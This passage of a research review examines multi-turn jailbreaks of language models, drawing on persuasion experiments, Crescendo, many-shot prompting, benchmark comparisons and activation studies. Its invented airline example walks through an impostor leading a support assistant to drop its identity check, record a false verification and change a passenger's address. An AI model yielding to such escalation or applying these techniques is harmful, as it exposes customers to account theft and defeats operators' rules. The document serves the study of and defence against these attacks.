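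An attacker can split a request for information across several messages more easily than a request for an action. The impostor in the airline example could ask in one message which details the assistant checks, in another where it sends recovery codes, and in a third how long a change of address takes, and then combine the answers. The impostor cannot obtain a refund in pieces, because a single tool call issues it, but can spread the argument for the refund over several messages.

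### Roles and claimed authority

In role-play, the attacker asks the model to play a character whose rules replace its own. The most famous character is DAN, short for "doing anything now", which users told ChatGPT to impersonate. *Do Anything Now* (2023) sorted 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online into 131 groups of similar wording. Only 11 groups had nine or more prompts. These included the original DAN text and its close variants, perhaps because users share and adapt prompts that work.

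Those prompts set up the whole role in one message, but an attacker can also introduce a role gradually over several turns, either for the model or for themselves. X-Teaming, one of the methods that Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested, uses several models to plan varied personas and routes through the conversation, then revise messages that score badly. At the airline, the role might be a tester in a training exercise. Any refund the assistant issued with its tool as part of that fiction would still pay out real money.

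An attacker who claims to be a tester is also claiming authority. Attackers may say that they have authority themselves or that someone with authority has approved the request. Either way, the attack depends on the model accepting a claim it cannot check. Under the ranking of sources described earlier, that claim carries no more weight than anything else a user types. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, groups claimed authority with other forms of persuasion, such as urgency and reminders of past cooperation.

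### Human persuasion techniques tested on models

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, from citing experts to making threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on at most a few hundred examples to rewrite plain harmful requests using any technique on the list. Within ten attempts, the rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A GPT-4 judge rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. A persuasive rewrite also changes a request's length and setting, so the result does not isolate the effect of persuasion.

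In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by pairing each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. They tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study, by asking GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations, with 1,000 runs of each prompt, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports that compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug request.

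In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues repeated their work on three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked the models how to synthesize six regulated substances and ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasion prompts. The table shows the results of both experiments by principle, with the control first.

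| Principle | What the prompt adds | GPT-4o mini, insults | Three newer models, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A link to a respected expert | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A smaller request, already granted | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
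| Social proof | A report that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family bond or shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Every principle helped in both experiments, but the size of the effect depends heavily on wording, and the researchers warn against reading the newer results as a ranking. Scarcity added 72 percentage points in one setting and 9 in the other. The two experiments also used different requests, so greater resistance in newer models may not explain the whole difference. The newer models did show some resistance, as their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them.

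Commitment, another case of the foot-in-the-door effect, had the largest effect in both experiments. Unlike the other prompts, though, the commitment prompt had one more turn than its control, so the extra turn itself could explain part of the gain. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports a test that makes this less likely. Jordan asked nine models for harsh opinions about kinds of institution, sometimes after a neutral factual question on the same subject. The opening question lowered compliance on all nine, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. A harmless first turn does not help by itself; in Crescendo and the commitment prompts, the first turn produced something the next request could build on.

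### After a refusal

Li and colleagues found that rewording a refused request and sending it again achieves little by itself. On GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repeated rewording 18%, and foot-in-the-door escalation 71%.

After a refusal, the published methods change more than the wording of the question. In Crescendo, the attacker edits the refused question, using the edit function in chat products such as ChatGPT, or starts a new conversation. The automated version deletes the question from the target's history, keeps it in its own log and tries up to ten other phrasings. A later implementation in *PsychoPass* (2026) can backtrack in this way only twice. ActorBreaker replaces the word that the target objected to with a reference to an earlier answer. In each case the attacker remembers the refusal, but the deletion leaves no trace of it in H.

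The airline's chat window has no edit button, so a refusal stays in H until the impostor opens a new chat. Jordan's main experiment tested whether an attacker can exploit a lasting refusal through the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person asks for too much, gets refused and then asks for less. Each model first received an exaggerated request, which demanded a complete ranking of institutions along with insults for anyone who disagreed, and then a moderate version, which asked for one opinion.

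On Claude Opus 5, compliance with the moderate request rose from 29.3% to 65.8%. It also rose on three other Anthropic models, but fell from 58.8% to 43.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The technique did not make any model significantly more compliant with requests that the models had refused in public test sets, and it made Opus 5 less compliant with them. Most of those requests sought something usable, such as instructions or code. A change of address is much more like those requests than like a request for an opinion, so the impostor probably gains more from starting a new chat than from retreating to a smaller request in the old one.

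### Attacks spread over separate sessions

*Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) describes an attack that sends every message in a new session with no shared memory. Each of the target's replies therefore depends only on the current message (rₜ = M(qₜ)), while the attacker keeps the earlier replies and uses them to write the next message. The model has to accept each message as a self-contained question from a stranger, since nothing in its context shows otherwise.

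Crescendo exploits safety checks that examine one exchange at a time. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) observes that models that keep no conversation history are inherently more resistant to Crescendo, but the lack of history also hides an attacker who returns repeatedly.

Rayhan and Jahan tested 13 models, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the attacks. Each opening request had nine follow-ups. The share of replies that an automated classifier judged unsafe ranged from 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 40% for two Gemini Flash models. These figures are rough because there were only 50 replies per model and the replies within a series depend on each other. All the models are older ones. The paper describes the attacker in one place as using only the last reply and in another as using the whole conversation record, so it is unclear how much that record contributed.

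An impostor who opens a new chat with the airline starts without any of the premises the assistant had accepted, unless the application keeps a memory between conversations. But the impostor still knows, for example, which details the assistant asks for and which explanations drew a sympathetic reply.

### The airline conversation, turn by turn

Suppose the impostor has seen a passenger's name, flight and travel date in a public post but doesn't know the booking reference or birth date. The impostor wants to replace the passenger's contact address with their own. In this version of the application, the lookup tool can find a booking by name and flight.

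The impostor first asks how customers can update their contact address after losing access to their e-mail. The assistant correctly explains that it will need a booking reference and a birth date, so the impostor now knows what the checks are. The question falsely implies that the impostor is a customer with this problem, but nothing the assistant has done so far depends on that.

In the second turn, the impostor gives the passenger's name and flight number and asks for public information, such as whether the flight is on time. The assistant answers and addresses the impostor by the passenger's name. It now treats the user as the passenger, and the name appears in its own reply as well as in the impostor's message.

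The impostor then explains that the booking reference is in the mailbox they cannot open, and asks what people in this position usually do. A model trained to be helpful may reply that other details of the trip can sometimes be used instead. H then contains the false premise that the rule has an exception, although the system prompt contains none.

In the fourth turn, the impostor supplies the route and the travel date and asks whether they match. The assistant looks up the booking and confirms that they do. It has treated these details as proof of identity, although anyone who saw the post knows them. This is the first clear breach of the airline's rules, because the assistant has discussed a booking without the reference or the birth date.

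Next the impostor asks for a summary of the conversation so far. The assistant writes that it has confirmed the customer's identity and needs only the new address. The false premise is that the required check has taken place. Here the assistant has written the false record itself, but an impostor could also paste in a forged one, as a later section discusses.

In the last turn, the impostor provides an address and asks the assistant to finish. The assistant treats the change as the final step of an approved request and writes the tool call, which the software then carries out. On its own, the sixth message looks like routine customer service because the steps that mattered came in the third and fourth turns.

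To get a refund, an impostor who has passed as the passenger must also get the assistant to accept one more false premise, that a long delay is a cancellation. They might first ask about the airline's policy on delays in general and then about this flight. A genuine customer who wants an undeserved refund needs only the premise about the delay, since their identity is real.

The conversation is invented, and an assistant could stop it by repeating its rule in the third turn. Zhang's tests of customer-service models ended at the first reply, so they cannot show how often an assistant would do this. Even after a refusal, the impostor could easily open a new chat, where H is empty, and ask about the lost mailbox in a different way.

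## Why does a model give way as a conversation goes on?

A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so any cause inside the model must lie in how it responds to a longer history. The next section examines a simpler explanation, that extra turns just give the attacker more attempts.

### Training that pulls in two directions

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two faults in safety training. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message in which refusing conflicts with the other two aims. The second is "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set, so it can understand some kinds of request that its safety training never covered.

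The researchers tested the first idea by comparing attacks that differed in one respect, using 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. One attack told the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. Training discourages a model from refusing such a harmless instruction, and a refusal rarely follows that kind of opening in ordinary text. GPT-4 gave a prohibited answer to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. Another attack banned the usual wording of a refusal and succeeded 25% of the time, but it never succeeded when the researchers reversed the rules. The numbers are small (22% against 6% is seven successes against two), though both differences are in the predicted direction.

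To test the second idea, they wrote requests in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits. GPT-4 gave a prohibited answer to 34% of the encoded requests. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the code. Training a model against one kind of attack did not protect it from others. Claude v1.3 refused every request framed as role-play, yet for each of the 32 requests at least one of the 28 attacks worked.

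Wei and colleagues call this evidence indirect because they could not inspect how the companies had trained the models. Their attacks were single messages, and they left multi-round attacks as an open question. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) extends both explanations to dialogue, arguing that a helpful model follows instructions from turn to turn and that safety training included few multi-turn conversations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to the second explanation by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

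The conflict is more one-sided in the airline case because only a rule in the system prompt opposes the model's trained tendency to help. Safety training gives the model little reason to refuse a change of address, as with refunds.

### Earlier replies as part of the input

In the Crescendo example, a request succeeded when it referred to the model's own earlier text and failed when it spelled out the same thing. To find out why, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token, in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They studied Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the activations associated with harmful output. In earlier tests, this hardening had reduced the success rate of various single-message attacks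 to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened version, compared with 64.2% against the original.

The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones in single exchanges. It was over 99% accurate on exchanges it had not seen. They then gave the model the final reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations, preceded by more or fewer of the earlier turns. As they restored turns, the probe generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first exchange they restored. Since the reply itself stayed the same, the difference came from the context.

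They also tested whether it mattered that the model had written the earlier replies. When they pasted the whole history into one user message, without the markers attributing replies to the assistant, the probe's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. The content of the replies mattered much more than their attribution. This fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that role markers have less influence than designers intend. But an attacker who pastes in a history has to write the replies that the model would supply in a real conversation.

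When Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented the model's final reply from drawing on its earlier ones, the probe classified more of the final reply as harmful in some conversations. The change was much smaller in others, where the researchers suspect the user's questions had most of the influence. This evidence, from five conversations and two versions of one model, suggests that the model gives way partly because of its own earlier replies. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may also have picked up some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations.

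### Hundreds of examples

If one earlier reply can influence the next, hundreds should influence it more strongly. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) with a single long prompt. They wrote a dialogue in which an assistant complied with one harmful request after another, then added the attacker's real request at the end. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples of compliance, but it worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested give the harmful answers on a questionnaire about malign personality traits.

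The effect followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the harmful reply's probability. It is large when the reply is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the starting level, α determines how fast the value falls as the number of examples n grows, and K is the lower limit, however many examples the attacker adds.

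Suppose K is zero, α is 0.5 and the probability of a harmful reply is 0.01% after one example. Each fourfold increase in n then halves the logarithm of the probability, so the probability rises to 1% after 4 examples, 10% after 16 and about 32% after 64. The first few examples multiply the probability by 100 but leave it low, so a test with only a few examples can make a model look safe.

Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia. This suggests the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, though similar curves do not prove a shared mechanism. If the attack does rely on in-context learning, developers will find it hard to remove the weakness without also making models worse at learning from examples. Standard safety training lowered the probability of a harmful reply when the prompt contained no examples,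 but α did not fall, so an attacker needed only a longer prompt. Training on the attack itself had the same result. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. But *PANDAS* (2025) tested five open models and found that more examples did not always increase success, possibly because developers had begun training against prompts of particular lengths. According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), harmful examples move the model's internal representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal, by an amount that depends on the number of examples. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites earlier research that linked the influence of false or harmful examples to model components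 that copy misleading patterns from the context.

The impostor has six turns rather than 256, and the airline's chat window does not accept invented assistant turns. They could paste a long dialogue into one message, and in the experiment changing the speaker labels barely affected α. But for a short conversation, the power law suggests only that each compliant reply makes the next somewhat more likely, and this effect depends on what the replies are about. The attack worked when the examples covered many kinds of harmful request, but failed when they all came from one kind unrelated to the final request. Harmless answers about flight times may therefore do little to make the assistant more likely to break a rule about identity.

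### Does the system prompt fade?

The airline's rules appear once, at the start of a context that keeps growing. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model keeps to such instructions. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed the system prompt. They used 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations.

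Compliance declined significantly within the eight rounds, although neither chatbot was attacking the other. The tested chatbot also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, which it could infer only from the other's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so they can be read as shares, including the share that goes to the system prompt. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, this share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have shrunk steadily with every token. The published plot covers 12 conversations and one of the model's many attention components, and Li and colleagues say it shows only that attention to the system prompt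 and adherence to it decline together.

They also artificially increased LLaMA2-chat-70B's attention to its system prompt. The model then complied with the prompt better, but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. The experiment shows that attention to the prompt can affect compliance, but not that the natural decline in attention caused the drift. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and worked better than the attention method in later rounds.

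Later work confirms the drift but casts doubt on forgetting as its cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which compliance fell as conversations grew longer across several model architectures. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed a word limit in its second and third replies as conflicting style requests accumulated, while GPT-4.1 kept to the limit. Llama returned to the limit after a reminder in the fourth turn.

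The strongest evidence against forgetting comes from *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which asked seven models to keep improving a research proposal within fixed constraints. The models could restate the constraints almost perfectly when asked, but their proposals stopped meeting those constraints. Pressure to improve had this effect whichever of the two judge models assessed the proposals, but estimates of how often a model broke a constraint it could recite depended on the judge. The instruction was still available to the model but had less effect than the more recent requests. Similarly, the airline's assistant might correctly quote the rule about birth dates in the sixth turn and still change the address.

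Models that follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it may still drift over a long conversation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave models one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one from the user, and found only a limited correlation between following the system prompt in that test and resisting drift. So an operator who checks the assistant with one blatant contradiction learns little about how it will behave after a long conversation. Training on long conversations may help. In *DIAL* (2026), which steers a model toward a chosen trait, this made the trait last better over ten turns, but a variant that named the trait only in the first turn still lost it from the second turn on.

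### Reading harmfulness from activations

A model may also give way because a gradual attack hides its purpose. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested whether signs of harm disappear from a model's activations as an attack proceeds. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B under three attacks described earlier: Crescendo, ActorBreaker (which the paper calls by its former name, ActorAttack) and X-Teaming. GPT-4o wrote the attacker's messages, with up to ten turns per attempt.

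To find a measure of harmfulness, they took 100 harmful goals and 100 benign ones on matching topics. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the attacker's message, averaged them for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | benign)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and v is a direction in activation space. The researchers could score a new message by how far its activations lay along v. They calculated one version of v from single requests and another from the final turns of full conversations, then tested both on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from a different collection. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

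The scores separated harmful conversations from benign ones poorly in early turns and much better in middle and late turns, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorBreaker. Separation was best when the model was given the whole conversation, and it generally fell when the researchers removed the history or put everything into one message. They also calculated a direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a stand-in for refusal. It aligned only weakly with the harmfulness direction. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harmfulness. They cite earlier work on single requests in which a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply.

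The result shows that a simple formula can extract information about harm from the activations, but not that this information affects the model's replies. Later messages are also more explicit, as the researchers note, so any system that represents their meaning would separate them better. The direction with the clearest rise came from final turns, so it should fit late turns best. A high AUROC means that two groups are easy to tell apart, but the model may not treat either as forbidden. To show a cause, researchers would have to change the activations along v during a conversation and see whether the model refused. Husieva and Alvarez leave that experiment to future work.

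This result and the earlier finding that a harmful reply looks more benign as turns accumulate may both hold, because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's final reply with a probe trained on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the attacker's messages and got their best results from a direction based on full conversations. A harmful conversation could look benign by the standards of single requests and still differ clearly from a benign conversation of the same length. The studies do disagree about putting the whole conversation into one message. This made almost no difference in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study but generally weakened the signal in Husieva and Alvarez's.

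Ordinary conversations also shift a model's activations. To build a detector, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, added up these shifts over whole conversations in six models. In a test set with occasional harmful instructions among routine steps, the plain sum separated attacks from benign runs with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.71. When they removed the directions in which benign runs usually move, the AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 0.98. Movement over several turns is therefore not in itself a sign of attack. Wang and colleagues also caution that a direction that predicts behaviour may not reliably control it.

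### A theorem about long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question mathematically. According to the paper's summary of its main result, if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring the behaviour out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. The proof needs stronger assumptions than this summary suggests.

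It treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

The weight w can be tiny but must be greater than zero. The first assumption is that every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 and +1, and that sentences drawn from P₋ score at most some negative number γ on average after any prompt. The second is that the two parts remain distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by more than a fixed amount β on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

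A prompt s changes the balance between the parts according to how well each one predicts it. The odds in favour of P₋ become

w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^β or more, so a long enough prompt overcomes any starting weight. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin, with a length in sentences of

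(1/β) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

If the bad part's weight w is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, four sentences are enough. If w is a thousand times smaller, the number needed rises only to five.

Further theorems, which need additional assumptions, cover system prompts and conversations. A protective system prompt does not prevent the attack, but the text the attacker needs grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. The attacker also needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's well-behaved replies strengthen P₊ and the attacker has to outweigh them. This is a reason to delete refusals from the history, as Crescendo does. The theorem does not account for replies that are harmless but useful for the attacker's next step.

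Wolf and colleagues could not extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a substitute. Text sampled from this copy made the original model misbehave after a few sentences, and a protective prompt delayed the effect by about one sentence. These results agree with the theory, but the experiment covered only two behaviours, one of which was disagreeableness, and the substitute may differ from any real component of the model.

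The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but it does not predict how often real attacks succeed. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling from P₋, which the impostor at the airline's chat window cannot do. Nobody knows w or β for a commercial model and a particular behaviour. β may also shrink as the prompt grows, as Anil and colleagues' power law suggests, because later examples add less than earlier ones. The theorem does not account for an operator who limits the length of messages or checks actions outside the model. Its guarantee also covers only the next sentence, whereas stealing an account takes a particular tool call that pairs the customer's booking with an address that is not the customer's.

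## Do several turns really work better than one message?

An attacker who sends ten messages has ten chances to get a harmful reply, even if the earlier messages don't make the model more likely to give one. A high success rate for multi-turn attacks can therefore mean that the earlier turns made the model more likely to comply, or only that the attacker tried more often.

Early comparisons could not separate the effect of using several turns from the effect of having a human attacker. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) cites a 70.4% success rate for people who attacked models over several turns as evidence of the "superior effectiveness of human-driven, multi-turn interactions". But a skilled person might also write better single messages than a program does. In *M2S*, the final version of the same paper, Ha, Kim and colleagues turned multi-turn attacks into single structured prompts, such as numbered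 lists, which remained effective. An attacker may therefore not need several turns to deliver an attack, although someone first had to hold the conversation to find out what worked.

The form of an attack makes some difference. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content could succeed as one message and fail as several, or the reverse, and that protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other.

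### Cisco's test of 15 models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) is the largest recent comparison. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single messages and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table shows attack success rates for seven models.

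| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Five of the 15 models had a multi-turn attack success rate more than 15 percentage points above their single-message rate. In single-message tests alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe, but the multi-turn rate for GPT-5.4 was more than twice as high. Success depended far more on the model than on the technique. Average success ranged only from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role-play, but within each technique the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

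All three Amazon models failed less often in conversations than on single messages. The clearest case is Nova 2 Lite, which failed on about a third of the single messages but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models. The extra turns are unlikely to have protected it, because an attacker with several turns could always open with the single message that works. More likely, Cisco's single messages were better attacks on the Amazon models than its conversations were. But if the two sets of attacks differ in quality, the number of turns may not explain the increases on other models either. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal".

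The study has other limits. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they had worked before, and Conley and Chang used the existing success labels without rechecking them. Each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the published margins of error too narrow. The models ran without an operator's system prompt or filters, and developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

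### Fixing the budget and the judge

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to find out how much of an attack's reported success comes from the conditions of the test. They ran five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each attack first ran with the settings and the judge model from its original paper, and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. The researchers then cut the budget to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also rescored the replies, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results on GPT-5:

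| Attack | Original settings and judge | Small budget | Three judges | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, which steers the conversation by how close each reply is in meaning to the goal, fell from 81.1% to 11.3%. Crescendo fell only from 24.1% to 18.3%, so it moved from last place to second. On the three other models tested, Crescendo came first under both restrictions.

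The budget matters because some attacks use a lot of it. Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly, ActorBreaker can switch to another actor, and X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy. For Foot-In-The-Door, nearly all of the drop in success rate came from the stricter scoring rather than the smaller budget. On Llama 3 8B, its rate was 93.1% with its own judge and 25.2% when all three judges had to agree, so the 94% average that its developers reported is probably high in large part because their judge was lenient. Conversations are hard to score because a reply can refuse the final request and still supply part of what the attacker wanted. However, requiring three judges to agree can only lower a rate, so the rates in the last column are too low if one judge is too strict.

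Zhang and colleagues also compared how X-Teaming and Crescendo use repeated runs. X-Teaming gave its message writer a different planned strategy for each run, while Crescendo kept one strategy and relied on random variation in wording. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs and X-Teaming eventually matched it, so repeating one strategy with some randomness worked about as well as deliberately varying the strategy.

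The quality of the messages still mattered. When the researchers swapped parts between attacks, replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages lowered success more than replacing its retry rules did. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under both restrictions, base each message on the last reply, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may explain their strength. But all five attacks use several turns, so the experiment cannot show how well a single message would have worked.

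### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for an impostor who keeps trying has a general form. With n independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of yielding to an attack at each turn, regardless of what came before. The chance that it yields at least once in ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten-turn conversations would then succeed about eight times as often as single messages only because they allow ten attempts, but a researcher comparing the two might attribute the difference to the conversation itself.

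The gaps in Cisco's results are small enough that repeated attempts could explain them. With a single-message rate of 2.74%, GPT-5.4 would reach its multi-turn rate of 24.68% after about ten independent tries. Claude Opus 4.5 would need about five tries to reach its own multi-turn rate, and Gemini 3 Pro about seven. An attacker can easily make that many attempts within a few conversations. However, the calculation treats all requests as equally difficult, and it does not prove that repetition caused the gaps.

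*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same confusion in published work on single-message jailbreaks. In one study, researchers sampled 392 replies per request for their own method and counted the request as a success if the best reply was harmful, but allowed the rival method only one reply. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival. But a request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

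Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the model's word choice set to very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a new attack that takes 50 tries ought to do better than sending the plain request that many times.

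Repeated attempts alone do not explain why several turns can work better than one message. In the comparison by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues described earlier, foot-in-the-door escalation worked far better on GPT-4o than rewording a refused request. This result calls for some caution, because the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' version of Foot-In-The-Door on the same model fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Turns in one conversation are also not independent, since a refusal that stays in the history may make the next refusal more likely, and an accepted premise may make it less likely.

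### Experiments that remove turns

A more direct test is to give similar attackers one message or several and compare the results. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) did this in *David vs. Goliath* with a small attacking model, which they trained by rewarding successful attacks. The target was a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, working as an assistant with tools in a simulated office, bank and travel agency. The attacker could only talk to the assistant. An attack generally counted as a success if the assistant made the forbidden tool call, so the main result did not depend on a judge's reading of the text.

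During training, the attacker limited to one message peaked at a 73.1% success rate, and the attacker allowed up to three turns peaked at 77.4%. Nellessen and Kachman had expected the attackers to develop elaborate social engineering, but both attackers settled on short, commanding requests written like system instructions. The one-message attacker used only about 70 tokens, though it had room for many more.

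Three independent tries, each with a 73.1% chance of success, would have succeeded at least once 98% of the time. The extra turns added much less than this, probably because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, but ten tries succeed on only about 33% of tasks, rather than the 40% expected if every task had a 5% rate, because repetition achieves nothing on the impossible half. When difficulty varies like this, repeated independent attempts always succeed on fewer tasks than the average rate predicts.

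Results from the same study fit this account. Before training, the attacker succeeded in 1.7% of single attempts and solved 15.0% of tasks within ten attempts, close to the 15.8% that the formula predicts. After training, it succeeded in 67.0% of single attempts but solved only 80.4% of tasks within ten, compared with the nearly 100% that the formula predicts. On most tasks, the trained attacker either succeeded on the first attempt or failed all ten.

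This is good evidence that an attack on a tool-using assistant does not need a long conversation. But it comes from one target model, and three turns are few compared with the ten that Crescendo can use. The attacker had also practised on that target throughout its training, so it had done much of its search for a good message before the test. On models it had not trained against, the one-message attack succeeded 56.0% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3% with GPT-5 Nano. The impostor at the airline's chat window cannot practise on a copy of the assistant and has to search for a good message in live conversations.

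In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of a successful conversation an attacker needs to repeat the attack. They took the attacker's messages from successful attacks of up to five turns, deleted the earliest ones and sent the rest in a new chat, where the target wrote new replies. They defined the effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that reaches the original score, within a small margin.

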